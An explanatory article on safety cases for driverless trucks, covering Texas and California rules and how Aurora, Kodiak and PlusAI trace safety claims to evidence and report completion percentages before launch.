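# Public reporting of safety case progress before launch, and what it can and cannot show

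## What a safety case is, and what companies publish about it before launch

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated environment. Engineers have long written safety cases for nuclear plants, oil platforms and aircraft, mostly for regulators. Companies that build driverless vehicles now write them too, and some report their progress publicly before launch. A few developers of driverless trucks publish the percentage of the case they have finished. Frontier AI developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, publish risk reports and other documents that serve some of the same purposes. How much an outsider can learn from these publications depends on what a safety case contains and how much of it the company shows.

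### The parts of a safety case

*Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) names four parts of a safety case: the objectives the system has to meet, the arguments that it meets them, the evidence for those arguments, and the scope within which all of this holds. For a vehicle, the scope is its operating domain, meaning the roads, weather, speeds and other conditions the case covers.

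The safety case for a truck that drives itself on an interstate consists of many claims, which are statements the developer has to show to be true. One claim might be that the truck stops safely if its main forward sensor fails. The evidence might be a series of track tests in which engineers cut power to the sensor at 65 miles an hour and the truck braked gently to a stop in about 210 metres. The tests do not establish the claim by themselves, so the developer also needs an argument, the reasoning that leads from the tests to the claim. The developer could argue that the truck can stop short of anything in its path because its remaining sensors detect a stationary obstacle at 250 metres and it needs 210 metres to stop.

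If heavy rain cuts the range of the remaining sensors to 150 metres, the track tests are still sound, but the claim no longer follows from them. The developer can either keep the trucks parked in heavy rain, which narrows the operating domain, or gather new evidence.

Writers most easily leave out the argument. Relevant information alone is not a safety case, as Buhl and colleagues stress, and neither is a checklist of good practices. The starting assumption is that the system is unsafe, and the developer has to explain why the evidence is strong enough to give that assumption up. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), by Feakins, Habli and Morgan at the University of York, found this argument missing in a published safety case template for AI systems. The template placed evidence directly under the claim that a system poses no risk of a novel cyberattack, with no reasoning in between.

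### Where the method comes from

The British nuclear industry introduced safety cases in 1965, according to Feakins and colleagues. Companies in energy, petrochemicals and transport had traditionally assured safety by building to fixed design rules. Buhl and colleagues trace the move away from this approach to accidents between the 1960s and the 1980s, after which critics objected that the rules gave companies little reason to examine the safety of a whole system. The best-known of these accidents was in 1988, when explosions and fire destroyed the Piper Alpha oil platform in the North Sea and killed 167 people. Lord Cullen's public inquiry recommended that operators submit a safety case for each installation. Regulations of 1992 legally required them to do so and to have each case accepted by the Health and Safety Executive. Aviation and defence also use safety cases, and Buhl and colleagues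 take their definition from the UK Ministry of Defence.

Usually the developer writes the safety case, someone else reviews it, and a person or body with the power to refuse permission makes the decision. A regulator often does both the review and the decision. It can demand the underlying test reports, send the case back, and withhold permission until the answers are good enough.

Safety cases have long been in use, but Buhl and colleagues concede that there is little empirical evidence that safety cases make systems safer. They report that practitioners mostly think safety cases work, while critics blame them for a false sense of assurance. Engineers use the term "paper safety" for a case written to confirm a decision already made. Feakins and colleagues add that a proper safety case runs from the start of development until the system goes out of service. On that view, a developer may finish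 the case it needs for launch but keeps revising it for as long as the trucks are on the road.

### Launching where nobody has to approve the case

The American company Aurora launched its first driverless trucks on the freight route between Dallas and Houston in the spring of 2025. Texas did not require a permit at the time. The state set some conditions on the vehicle, such as insurance, a recording device and the ability to obey traffic law, and it barred state agencies and cities from adding others.

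Texas has since changed the law with *S.B. No. 2807*, passed in 2025, which made it an offence to carry goods or passengers commercially without a human driver unless the company holds a state authorization. The requirement became enforceable on 28 May 2026, according to *Automated Vehicles Regulatory Program*, the Texas DMV's guide for applicants. Driverless truck companies in Texas now need state authorization, but they don't need anyone to approve their safety cases, which are not part of the application.

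The company supplies its contact details and a description of each vehicle. It certifies that the state's Department of Public Safety has its plan for how emergency crews should deal with the truck. It also signs a statement acknowledging six things about every vehicle, including that the truck can reach a "minimal risk condition", a stable stop, if the driving system fails. That claim resembles the sensor claim in the example above, but Texas accepts it with a signature, without the tests and argument a safety case would require. If the application is complete, the department "shall approve" it, in the words of the Texas Legislature, and the authorization never expires.

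Texas DMV's *Chapter 220. Automated Motor Vehicles* (2025), which adopts the department's rules and answers comments on them, records that the City of Dallas asked for "robust safety documentation", including crash history. The City of Austin wanted companies to report major changes to the operating domain. Austin's request was shrewd because a safety case holds only within its domain, so it may not cover a truck that starts driving in the rain. The department replied to both cities that the statute gave it no authority to require these things, but added that a company might have to update its signed statement if a change of domain affected one of the six points.

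The state's main powers apply after launch. The Texas Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) can suspend or restrict a company's authorization if a vehicle is not in safe condition and its operation has caused serious bodily injury or is likely to. The department must normally notify the company first and give it time to correct the problem. The department announced in *Texas Begins Enforcement of Commercial Automated Vehicle Requirements* (2026) that members of the public can look up whether a company holds an authorization and file complaints.

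California, by contrast, opened its roads to heavy driverless trucks and required a structured safety case along with 500,000 miles of testing at each phase (California DMV, *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit*, 2026). The law firm Covington explains in *California's new AV rules open door to heavy-duty deployment* (2026) that the case must cover at least 14 safety areas and that the state's motor vehicle department evaluates its substance, with outside technical help if it wants it. Certain changes to the operation require a modified permit and further safety case work. Aurora and its competitor Kodiak received the first permits to test autonomous trucks under these rules in August 2026, days after the Teamsters union sued to have the rules repealed (Popa, *California's first self-driving trucks are already testing*, 2026).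 Even so, the public does not automatically see what the regulator sees. When companies raised concerns about confidentiality, the department answered that any outside experts would work under confidentiality terms.

Federal law does not yet require a safety case, but it may in the future. *House Passes Autonomous Vehicles Framework for Commercial Motor Vehicles* (Peters, Fischer and Little, 2026) describes the BUILD America 250 Act, a bill that would require manufacturers to show through a documented safety case that a driverless commercial vehicle performs at least as safely as a human-driven one. Despite that title, only a House committee had passed the bill, by 62 votes to 2. The full House never voted on it, according to Land Line's *Dec. 11 highway bill deadline looms* (2026), and the next Congress may start over.

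A second bill, the SELF DRIVE Act, would require manufacturers to develop a safety case and "make it available to regulators", according to the law firm Sidley's *Members of Congress Propose a New Bill to Regulate Autonomous Vehicles*. Todd Spencer, who heads an association of independent truck drivers and opposes the bill, objected in a letter quoted by The Trucker that companies would not need to hand the case over before deployment, "or possibly even at all". His members have an interest in the outcome, but the two descriptions are compatible, because a company can make a document available without anyone having read it by launch day.

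When a company reports on its safety case to the public, it chooses what to show, and readers can neither demand a missing test report nor delay the launch. The company makes the launch decision internally. At Aurora, staff called Safety Case Leads judge whether the evidence for each claim is sufficient, and a group of senior people, with chief executive Chris Urmson as the accountable executive, decides whether to launch. *Getting Ready for Driverless Operations*, which Aurora published before its launch, describes this process and notes that business and legal considerations are part of it. Outsiders cannot independently verify from the document whether the reviewers are as strict as Aurora says.

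### Five things a company may publish

People loosely say a company is "publishing its safety case" when it has published something much smaller. They use this or similar terms for five kinds of document.

**The framework** is the list of claims, without the evidence. Aurora's starts with the claim that its self-driving vehicles are acceptably safe to operate on public roads, and divides it into five narrower claims, that the vehicles are proficient, fail-safe, continuously improving, resilient and trustworthy. A reader can use a framework to look for missing claims, but not to tell whether any claim is true. Frontier AI developers use "safety framework" differently, to mean a company-wide policy on managing risk, as Buhl and colleagues explain, whereas a safety case concerns one particular system.

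**The full case** contains the claims, arguments and evidence together. Of the company's own documents, only this one would let an outsider check the reasoning from 210 metres of braking to a safe stop.

**A completion percentage** is the company's figure for how much of its safety case is finished. Aurora reported 97 percent for the end of October 2024. Companies calculate this figure in different ways.

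**A narrative safety report** describes the company's approach in prose. Aurora's *Getting Ready for Driverless Operations* is one, though it also contains the percentage and an outline of the framework. Aurora writes that it simulated a set of real fatal collisions on Interstate 45, with its system replacing the vehicle that had started each one, and that none of the collisions would have happened. The report doesn't give the number of collisions or the simulation's assumptions, so readers can't evaluate the method. Aurora calls the document a high-level overview.

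**An outsider's findings** are what a person or group outside the development team concluded after examining the safety case. Their value depends on what the company let the outsider see and whether the outsider could publish unfavorable findings.

Narrative reports are the most common kind, and they are among the hardest to check. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, the federal vehicle safety regulator, has for nearly a decade invited companies to submit voluntary self-assessments. Covington observes that manufacturers have tended to submit high-level descriptions of their products, which the agency neither approves nor comments on. Frameworks and percentages are less common, and the percentages come from a handful of truck developers. Full cases and detailed outside findings appear to be rare, though this is an impression from the documents in circulation, not a count. One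 reason is that a full case can be very long, because it analyses individual components as well as the whole system. Another is that it would show competitors how the product works and where its makers think it is weak.

### Why report before launch at all

One good reason for companies to report progress before they can show everything is that it can commit them publicly to a condition for launch. Aurora wrote before its launch, "We will not launch driverless operations until our safety case is closed." Aurora considers a case closed when its own reviewers have accepted the evidence for the claims, so the promise is weaker than a regulator's veto. Still, a company that has published such a condition cannot quietly drop it when money runs short or a competitor gets ahead, and any employee who thinks the condition is unmet can point to the published statement. Aurora's document also links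 to its letter to shareholders, who can sue a listed company that misleads them on something important.

Early reporting also makes delays visible. Aurora published its 97 percent figure alongside a planned launch in April 2025 and said it expected to update the figure before then. If the figure had stalled, or if April had passed with drivers still in the cabs, anyone could have asked why. Without a published date and figure, outsiders can't see a delay or a decision to hurry.

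Publishing before launch also gives customers and officials time to ask questions. Customers can ask what the trucks will and will not do. Aurora told them that over 80 percent of commercial loads on the route needed no on-site support. It expected roughly 90 percent at launch, not 100 percent, because some problems, such as a burst tyre, would always need a person on site. Officials can ask which roads and weather the case covers. Aurora also promised to talk to government leaders and first responders before the first driverless run, which Texas law did not then require.

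The emergency plan that a company must file under the new law covers how to reach its support staff, tow the truck safely and tell whether the driving system is engaged. Austin had asked for hands-on training before deployment, and for the state to pass the plans on to local departments. The Texas DMV replied that this was also outside its authority. So a fire or ambulance crew in Austin that wants to practise on a driverless truck before the first one arrives still depends on the company announcing its plans early enough for the crew to ask.

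## How a safety claim is traced to its evidence

The safety case for a driverless truck is too large for one person to keep track of. Aurora (2022) reports that its framework contains hundreds of claims and thousands of pieces of evidence. Engineers therefore need traceability, the ability to follow a safety claim down to its evidence and a piece of evidence up to every claim that rests on it. An engineer who discovers that a test was faulty can then find every claim that relied on it. If a company published these links, outsiders could also use them to check its claims.

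### The tree of claims

Engineers usually draw a safety case as a tree in Goal Structuring Notation, which researchers at the University of York developed in the 1990s. The broadest claim is at the top and the evidence is at the bottom. Rectangles hold claims, called "goals", and parallelograms hold strategies, which explain how the author has divided a claim into narrower ones. Rounded boxes give the context, such as the operating domain, and circles stand for evidence. A small diamond under a claim means the author has not yet developed the support for it.

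Strategies matter because narrower claims can all be true while the broader claim they support is false. Suppose a developer supports the claim "the truck stops safely after any fault" with separate claims about faults in the sensors, brakes and steering. If the main computer can also fail, the broader claim doesn't follow. A strategy that reads "consider every component whose failure could cause a crash" would give a reviewer a reason to ask about the computer.

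According to *An Overview of the Safety Case Framework* (Lieu, 2021), Aurora mixes this notation with ordinary prose. Aurora gives a one-sentence claim for each of the five branches below its top claim. "Proficient" means that the vehicle is acceptably safe when everything is working, and "fail-safe" means that it is acceptably safe when something breaks. "Resilient" covers foreseeable misuse and unavoidable events. "Continuously improving" means that the company evaluates and resolves every identified safety problem that poses an unreasonable risk. "Trustworthy" concerns the company itself, including its safety culture, its audits and what it tells the public.

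Aurora's safety case for its trucks includes claims about the company itself. Aurora reasons that the claims in the other four branches are more likely to be accurate if the organisation is sound and outsiders can verify what it tells them. *Aurora自动驾驶安全案例框架* (2021), published by the Chinese trade site 电子技术应用, reproduces an English list of the lower-level claims that includes this reasoning. Aurora updated its own version in January 2023, so some of the wording may have changed.

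The framework is a master list from which Aurora selects the claims that apply to a particular kind of operation. In 2022, its safety case for driving with an operator behind the wheel had about 200 claims, and its case for driving with nobody on board had almost 500. Aurora's *Safety Case Framework Development and Tailoring* (2021) gives the example of a claim that only qualified operators can access the vehicle keys, which no longer applies once there is no operator. Other claims then become necessary, such as that the truck can reach a stable stop by itself after a fault.

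The same document separates two kinds of evidence. Product evidence describes the truck and includes specifications, test plans and test results. Process evidence describes how the company produced the product evidence, for example an internal audit confirming that the engineers followed their own test procedure. Aurora wants both because a good test result is weak evidence if nobody knows how the engineers obtained it.

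### How Aurora closes a claim

Aurora assigns each claim to a team. Beuse and Lieu (2023) write in *Assurance Through Safety Cases*, a conference paper for Aurora, that one owner should also be responsible for getting the evidence finished. They found this hard to arrange when the work crossed departments, as work on a self-driving truck often does.

Aurora describes four steps for closing a claim. The team begins with a "definition of done", which sets out what evidence would satisfy the claim. It then assembles that evidence from road driving, simulation, hardware design and other sources. A Safety Case Lead assesses the evidence and can ask for more. When the evidence meets expectations, Aurora closes the claim.

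It makes sense to set the standard before seeing the results, because a team that sets it afterwards can choose one the results already meet. But a strict assessor can't make up for a weak definition. If the definition for a braking claim requires 50 tests on dry roads, the team can supply 50 well-run tests and close the claim without testing on wet roads.

The assessors and the developers also work for the same company. Aurora recorded no revenue in the third quarter of 2023, when it was closing the claims for its first route, so everyone involved eventually needed a launch. The Safety Case Leads judge the evidence against what Aurora calls "internal standards", though the need for a launch doesn't show that they were lenient.

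Aurora's *Driverless Safety Report 2025* (2025) explains that when the truck fails to meet a requirement in testing, the company identifies the risk and either resolves it, mitigates it or has its Safety Review Board, a group of senior leaders, accept it. Accepting some risk is normal in engineering, since no truck can be perfectly safe, but a reader who sees the word "closed" may assume the truck passed every test. Aurora doesn't say whether a claim closes when the board accepts the risk behind a failure.

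### An example: avoiding a sideswipe

In November 2023, Aurora's chief executive, Chris Urmson, described to investors how the company had developed its system's response to sideswipes (Insider Monkey, *Aurora Innovation, Inc. (NASDAQ:AUR) Q3 2023 Earnings Call Transcript*, 2023). He said that sideswipes are among the most common collisions for trucks, and that Aurora had designed its system to respond to them as its expert drivers would. He showed simulations in which the system responded as human operators had in similar situations, at a time when the system could not yet handle those situations reliably.

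Urmson also showed a real near miss. One of Aurora's trucks was travelling south on Interstate 45 when a trailer in the next lane almost clipped it. The truck detected the threat, checked for space on the right shoulder and moved over, briefly crossing the shoulder line. Urmson said Aurora was now confident in this ability and was completing the final validation.

He did not say which claim the example supported, so its place in the tree is a guess. The table shows one plausible chain, based on the 2021 list of claims, with several links invented to complete it.

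| Link | Content | Public or invented |
|---|---|---|
| Top claim | The vehicles are acceptably safe to operate on public roads | Public |
| G1 | The vehicle is acceptably safe during normal operation | Public |
| G1.2 | The vehicle performs acceptably in its operating domain | Public |
| G1.2.3 and G1.2.3.3 | Its subsystems, including motion planning, perform acceptably there | Public |
| G1.2.3.3.2 | The performance of motion planning suits the operating domain | Public |
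| Narrower claim | The truck responds safely when a vehicle in the next lane drifts towards it | Invented |
| Definition of done | The truck avoids contact in all of 2,000 varied simulations and stays on the paved surface | Invented |
| Tests | Simulated sideswipes and the near miss on Interstate 45 | Partly public: Urmson showed selected examples |
| Result | The truck passes all 2,000 simulations on a named software version | Invented |
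| Decision | A Safety Case Lead accepts the result and Aurora closes the claim | Process public, decision invented |

The public part of the chain leaves out the claims specific to sideswipes. It does include a few examples of testing, which Aurora picked for a presentation to investors. Those examples show that the truck can avoid a sideswipe, but a safety case needs to establish how reliably it does so. Urmson gave neither the number of simulations nor the number of failures.

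He did hint at a standard when he said that the truck's response matched that of human operators. Matching human operators could be a reasonable definition of done, and so could avoiding contact, but a truck could meet the first standard without meeting the second, because even an expert driver cannot avoid every sideswipe.

The same simulations would probably support claims elsewhere in the tree. Claim G1.3, in another part of the proficient branch, is that Aurora has appropriately tested the vehicle before releasing it. The strategy given beneath it in the 2021 list is to show that the engineers have tested every requirement, then show that the tests were rigorous, using peer review and successive tests of the software units, the subsystems and the whole vehicle. Aurora would measure the strategy's success by how often hazardous events occurred in testing. A neighbouring claim, G1.3.1.4,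 is that the tests are "validated and representative". If the simulated sideswipes were unlike real ones, both this claim and the one about motion planning would be in doubt.

### Looking for reasons to doubt a claim

A developer who only gathers support for its claims may never notice their flaws. In Assurance 2.0, an approach to safety cases, computer scientists Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby ask authors to search for defeaters, which are reasons to doubt a claim, an inference or a piece of evidence, and to write them into the safety case. The author must then answer each defeater, change the case or openly accept the remaining doubt. Answered defeaters stay on record so that later reviewers can see which doubts the author considered. Bloomfield and Rushby say an author should finish only after looking hard enough to believe that no credible new information would overturn the conclusion.

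On Interstate 45, the truck avoided being sideswiped by moving partly onto an empty shoulder. But Aurora also expected its trucks to drive through construction zones with barriers, where there may be no shoulder. This is a possible defeater for the sideswipe claim, because tests with a clear shoulder would not support a claim about the whole operating domain.

A different kind of defeater would challenge the evidence itself. For example, the simulated trailers might drift smoothly, while real ones sway. If the truck hit a trailer that an alert driver would have avoided, the collision would count directly against the claim.

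Aurora describes a search for dangerous situations that serves some of the same purpose. Its engineers sort driving scenarios by whether they are known and whether the truck can handle them safely. For example, the engineers knew that the truck was not designed for icy roads, so Aurora does not send driverless trucks out in those conditions. Situations nobody has thought of are harder to address. Aurora gives the example of a developer who had never considered that a truck might carry windmill blades, so the developer's system failed to track such a load properly. Aurora says its own system has encountered oversized loads and knows how to respond. The company looks for such gaps through analysis, brainstorming, simulation and driving.

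These examples are informative, but a full list of defeaters, with Aurora's answers, would let outsiders see whether anyone had asked about the missing shoulder.

### When a closed claim should open again

Tracing upwards from evidence to claims matters when something changes. If engineers discover an error in how their simulator models trailers, they need to find every claim that depends on simulated trailers, including claims that other teams closed months earlier. Without a record of which claims rely on which evidence, they would have to search the entire case or rely on memory.

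The record also has to include versions. A simulation result is evidence about one release of the driving software, running on particular hardware in one version of the simulator. Aurora tracks versions of its own software and of parts from other companies, such as sensor firmware and the truck's control units. If a new release changes how the truck plans its path, the old sideswipe results no longer establish that the truck is safe. The engineers can rerun the simulations or show that the change could not have affected the results. Beuse and Lieu expect evidence about the product to change as the system improves, and evidence about the company's processes to change less often.

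A new route or a wider operating domain can undermine the evidence even if the software doesn't change. At launch, Aurora limited its driverless trucks to sustained winds of 25 miles an hour and gusts of 35. In stronger winds, a neighbouring trailer may swing further, and the truck itself is harder to keep in its lane. Before raising the limits, Aurora would need to reopen the sideswipe claim and check that the evidence covers stronger winds.

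An incident should also prompt a review of the relevant safety claim, though it does not always prove the claim false. If a trailer hit one of Aurora's trucks from the side, investigators would have to ask whether a different response by the truck could have prevented the collision. Even if not, they might learn that such collisions are more common than the developer had assumed.

UL 4600, a voluntary standard for the safety of autonomous products first published in 2020, calls for safety performance indicators. These are measurements with thresholds, each tied to a claim in the safety case. For the sideswipe claim, a developer might count how often its trucks pass within half a metre of another vehicle at highway speed. A count above the threshold would be evidence against the claim, even if there had been no collisions.

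Aurora explains its indicators with the example of hard braking. A single hard stop may be a success, because the truck avoided a crash, but a rising rate of hard stops suggests that something has changed and prompts an investigation. Aurora writes that its indicators support many claims. It does not publish their thresholds or say which claim each indicator supports, so outsiders cannot tell what reading would make Aurora reopen a claim.

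UL 4600 lists subjects that a safety case has to address and requires an independent assessment of the case, but it sets no pass mark for driving. Beuse and Lieu say it emphasizes repeatable assessment of how thorough a safety case is. They also note that the standard deliberately excludes road tests of prototypes with a human operator on board, so Aurora had to write its own claims for those tests.

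Aurora says it follows a process to ensure that its safety case "remains closed" when it adds routes or software. The public can't tell from this whether engineers recheck every affected claim before a release, which would be good practice, or check very little, because the safety case would appear closed either way.

### What an outsider can trace

Aurora's public claims often omit the criteria for meeting them. One claim says that unplanned emergency manoeuvres are "sufficiently low" in frequency, and another that potentially harmful events are below a target, but the list gives no numbers. Beuse and Lieu say Aurora deliberately kept the wording flexible so that it would not have to rewrite the framework whenever an industry standard became outdated. That is reasonable for a framework that has to last, but outsiders cannot test whether a rate is sufficiently low without knowing what rate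 would be too high.

Aurora's earlier report on the fatal collisions its system had avoided in simulation did not give the number of cases. Aurora later said there were 29 in which its system could have been driving the vehicle that started the collision, drawn from fatal crashes involving heavy trucks on the Dallas to Houston route between 2018 and 2022. This added detail is useful because readers could look for the same crashes in public records, but they still could not rerun the simulations or find out which claim the result helped to close.

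An example in Beuse and Lieu's paper may be the closest thing to a published claim with its evidence. Claim G5.1.1.1.3 is that Aurora continually reviews the industry's standards and best practices and documents how it follows them. The paper doesn't provide the evidence, but says it "might include" a procedure for finding new standards, a library of existing ones and documents showing how Aurora conforms to each.

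The status of individual claims is also mostly hidden. Aurora's *Third Quarter 2023 Shareholder Letter* (2023) reported on claims in groups. Aurora had closed all the claims about its driving hardware and support services that it needed for launch. Three other claims depended on tests with a truck its partners were still developing, and a "small number" of software claims were running late. The letter did not identify any of them. According to Insider Monkey, Urmson told an analyst that the software claims were late because building the tests had taken longer than expected. That explanation helps distinguish claims that are open for lack of a test from claims that are open because the truck keeps failing, but investors had no evidence for it beyond his statement.

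After launch, a reader could infer the status of every claim at once. Aurora had promised not to launch until its safety case was closed, and its *Guiding the Industry* reports that the company used the framework to validate its decision to launch. If Aurora kept its promise, it had closed any claim about sideswipes by then. A reader could not infer from this how good the evidence was.

Readers can trace a few of the framework's claims all the way to their evidence. One is that the framework itself is public, which anyone can confirm by looking at it. Another is that Aurora has set up a safety advisory board of outside experts, and Aurora names the members. These claims concern openness and organisation and reveal very little about how the truck drives. A broader claim in the same branch, G5.1.3, is that Aurora provides "appropriate, verifiable evidence of safety and performance" to people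 outside the company. Judged by the sideswipe example, Aurora has not met that standard in public, though it may have shown more to regulators or customers in private.

Beuse and Lieu wrote that every company building this technology should "openly share their safety case", but they opposed a legal requirement to have one. They suggested a report that would set out the claims and put the main evidence in context, so that readers would not have to go through thousands of underlying documents. Aurora's 2025 safety report follows the five branches of the framework, but it does not go through the claims one by one.

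PlusAI, which is developing a driverless system for factory-built trucks, says it shares the top three levels of its framework. Its main claim is that the system "meets the requirements for safe operation on public roads", but a reader can't tell from this who set the requirements. The five branches, called Understand, Design, Develop, Prove and Deploy, roughly follow the stages of development, so a failure such as a sideswipe has no obvious place among them. PlusAI describes the supporting evidence only by type, as metrics, plans and reports, so a reader can't connect a claim with a particular test. It also publishes a completion percentage for its safety case, as Aurora and Kodiak do. A reader who has only Kodiak's percentage can't trace any claim to its evidence, because the figure doesn't show what the claims are.

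## The completion percentages that driverless truck companies have published

Aurora, Kodiak and PlusAI have published completion percentages for their safety cases. Aurora was first, and only its figure has reached 100 percent. Its trucks began driverless deliveries in April 2025, so readers can compare its full series of percentages with what happened next. Kodiak planned to launch its long-haul service by the end of 2026, and PlusAI planned to launch in 2027.

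| Company and measure | What the company counts | Date of the figure | Figure | Launch planned for |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aurora, Autonomy Readiness Measure (ARM) | Weighted completeness of all claims for the launch route | End of March 2023 | 44% (by subtraction) | End of 2024 |
| | | End of June 2023 | 65% (by subtraction) | End of 2024 |
| | | 30 September 2023 | 84% | End of 2024 |
| | | Mid-January 2024 | 93% | End of 2024 |
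| | | End of October 2024 | 97% | April 2025 |
| | | End of January 2025 | 99% | April 2025 |
| | | April 2025 | 100% | Launched 27 April 2025 |
| Kodiak, Autonomy Readiness Measure (ARM) | Claims and evidence that Kodiak considers "materially complete" | November 2025 | 78% | End of 2026 |
| | | February 2026 | 84% | End of 2026 |
| | | April 2026 | 86% | End of 2026 |
| | | July 2026 | 91% | End of 2026 |
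| | | End of August 2026 | 93% | End of 2026 |
| | | After August 2026 | 96% | End of 2026 |
| | | Third-quarter results call, autumn 2026 | 99% | End of 2026 |
| PlusAI, Safety Case Readiness (SCR) | Progress in completing the engineering evidence for deployment | Two earlier half-years | 75%, then 86.1% | 2027 |
| | | Second half of 2025 | 90.1% | 2027 |
| | | First half of 2026 | 93.4% | 2027 |

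Aurora's first three figures come from its results call in November 2023. According to Insider Monkey, Urmson said that ARM had reached 84 percent, up 19 points during the third quarter and 40 points since the end of the first quarter. Those increases imply 65 percent at the end of June and 44 percent at the end of March.

In February 2025, Aurora's *Fourth Quarter 2024 Shareholder Letter* (2025) called Aurora the only company in the industry offering "this level of transparency". PlusAI introduced its own measures later that year, and Kodiak had published a figure by November. PlusAI now updates its figures every six months. Its chart starts in the first half of 2024, before it introduced the measures, so it published the earliest points retrospectively.

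### What each company counts

Urmson gave investors two descriptions of ARM in November 2023. He called it a weighted measure of completeness across all the claims for the launch route. He also said it reflected the percentage of work needed to get from one milestone, "feature complete", to another, "Aurora Driver Ready". Aurora had reached feature complete at the end of March 2023. If ARM had covered only the work after that point, it would have started at zero, but it started at 44 percent. The first description therefore fits the figures better, and Aurora had presumably finished some of the claims before the milestone.

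Aurora Driver Ready was also a narrower goal than a closed safety case, because it left out the claims that had to wait for the truck itself. Urmson explained that it covered what Aurora controlled. At that point, Aurora would be confident that its hardware and software were safe to use on the road once fitted to an appropriate truck.

By February 2025, Aurora was using ARM to report progress toward closing the whole safety case for the Dallas to Houston route, and its shareholder letter no longer mentioned Aurora Driver Ready. Closing the whole case was a broader goal, but Aurora still described ARM as a weighted measure of completeness across all claims. If Aurora added the remaining truck claims to the calculation, the 84 percent from 2023 and the 97 percent from 2024 are on different scales.

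A question on the November 2023 call suggests that the scale stayed the same. George Gianarikas, an analyst at Canaccord Genuity, recalled that Aurora had expected to complete 95 percent of the safety case by the end of 2023 and the last 5 percent after integration tests with the truck. If he remembered correctly, the truck claims were part of the total from the start, and Aurora Driver Ready was a point on the way to 100 percent. His recollection of an earlier statement is not conclusive evidence.

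Kodiak uses the same name for a different calculation. Its ARM is the percentage of claims and supporting evidence in its long-haul safety case that it considers materially complete, according to Heavy Duty Trucking's *Kodiak* (2026). A claim can be "materially" complete while some work on it remains, if Kodiak thinks that work is minor. It is also unclear how Kodiak combines claims with evidence. A claim supported by 20 test reports might count as one item, or as 21 if each report is counted too.

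PlusAI (2026) defines SCR as progress toward completing the engineering evidence that safe commercial deployment requires. It has also described SCR as a measure of how complete, mature and well supported by evidence the safety case is. If maturity counts, a half-finished claim may earn partial credit. PlusAI reports SCR to a tenth of a point, which could represent one claim in a safety case of a thousand claims or a slight change in someone's judgment of how mature the evidence is.

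### Why the figures cannot be ranked

The choice of what to count can greatly change the percentage. Suppose a safety case has 90 simple claims that take a week each and ten difficult ones that take nine weeks each. A team that has finished only the simple claims would report 90 percent if it counted claims, but 50 percent if it weighted them by effort, because it has done 90 of the 180 weeks of work. Aurora says it weights its claims, but the shareholder letters in which it reported 99 and 100 percent do not give the weights.

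The companies are also measuring different safety cases. At launch, Aurora's case covered daytime driving in clear weather between Dallas and Houston, with two types of trailer, according to its *First Quarter 2025 Shareholder Letter* (2025). PlusAI's latest software adds night driving and construction zones.

Kodiak writes a separate safety case for each operating environment, and its published ARM is for long-haul highway driving. At the end of June 2026, the company already had 35 trucks running with nobody in the cab in the Permian Basin, an oil-producing region. The ARM of 91 percent in July therefore did not mean that those trucks were running on an unfinished case.

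A company can also raise its percentage by reducing what the safety case covers. If it has closed 900 of 1,000 claims, and 60 of the open ones concern driving at night, it can drop those 60 by deciding to launch in daylight only. Its figure then rises from 90 percent to nearly 96 percent without any new evidence. The decision may be sensible, since a truck that doesn't drive at night doesn't need to be shown to be safe then, but readers would misunderstand the increase unless the company told them about the change. None of the three companies is known to have raised its figure this way.

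All three companies have reached 93 percent, but with different lengths of time left before their actual or expected launches. PlusAI announced 93.4 percent on 10 August 2026 and expected to launch at some point in the following year. Kodiak AI (2026) announced 93 percent on 8 September and expected to launch within four months. Aurora reached 93 percent in January 2024 and launched 15 months later. Kodiak's headline used the words "Safety Case Readiness", which is PlusAI's name for its own measure, so a reader who saw both announcements could easily think the two companies had made equal progress.

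### How long the last points took

Aurora's ARM rose by 49 points in the nine and a half months from the end of March 2023 to the middle of January 2024. The last seven points took another 15 months, and Aurora had gained only four of them by the end of October 2024.

In September 2023, Aurora had 16 points left and had just gained 19 in one quarter, so a reader who assumed a steady pace would have expected it to finish by the end of the year. If Gianarikas remembered the company's forecast correctly, Aurora was more cautious and expected 95 percent at the end of 2023 and a complete safety case in the first half of 2024. The first part of that forecast was nearly right, since ARM stood at 93 percent two weeks into January, but the safety case closed about ten months after the end of June 2024.

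The first sign of trouble came while ARM was still rising fast. On the November 2023 call, Urmson said that Aurora Driver Ready would slip from the end of the year to around the end of March 2024 because the software claims were running late. He assured investors that this would not affect the launch, planned for the end of 2024. The launch later moved to April 2025. The warning was a better guide to the launch date than the assurance, although the late claims may not have caused that delay.

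Aurora may have finished slowly because it left the hardest claims until last. Teams usually close the claims they have evidence for first, and what remains may need a new test method or a truck that doesn't exist yet. Aurora said that closing several software claims raised the figure from 97 to 99 percent, and that the last point came from the remaining software and vehicle claims. So Aurora was still closing software claims a year after it had expected to reach Aurora Driver Ready. Some of these may have been closed earlier and then reopened because of new software.

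Staffing may also have contributed to the slowdown. Urmson said that only a limited part of the team was working on the late claims and that Aurora had chosen not to move more people onto them. It was already assigning some engineers to later work, such as cutting costs and preparing the trucks for more places and conditions. A measure weighted by work can rise more slowly because the work is hard or because fewer people are doing it, and Aurora's figures don't distinguish the two.

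Aurora also published a measure of how its trucks performed on the road. Its Autonomy Performance Indicator was the share of miles that the trucks covered without help from anyone on site. Aurora's launch target was for about 90 percent of loads to need no such help. The average for the last quarter of 2024 was 79 percent because of a software problem in the first two weeks. Aurora fixed the problem, and the average for the rest of the quarter was 88 percent. None of the published ARM figures was lower than the one before. This is not necessarily a fault in ARM, which measures something different, but a reader who followed only ARM would have missed the software problem.

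Kodiak's ARM has risen faster in its latest reports. It gained seven points from February to July 2026, then eight more by the third-quarter results call in the autumn. In NewsBreak's *Kodiak AI Q3 2026 Earnings Call Transcript* (2026), chief executive Don Burnette gave much of the credit to Breakpoint, Kodiak's in-house simulation system. He said it produced results up to 16 times faster than the outside tools Kodiak had used before, at less than 2 percent of the cost, and could run more than two million simulations an hour.

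Faster simulation is a plausible reason for the acceleration, since Urmson had blamed Aurora's late software claims partly on the time it took to build tests. Kodiak could also draw on lessons from its Permian Basin operation. But a new simulator needs its own evidence that it is realistic, because any error in it would recur across the two million simulations it runs each hour.

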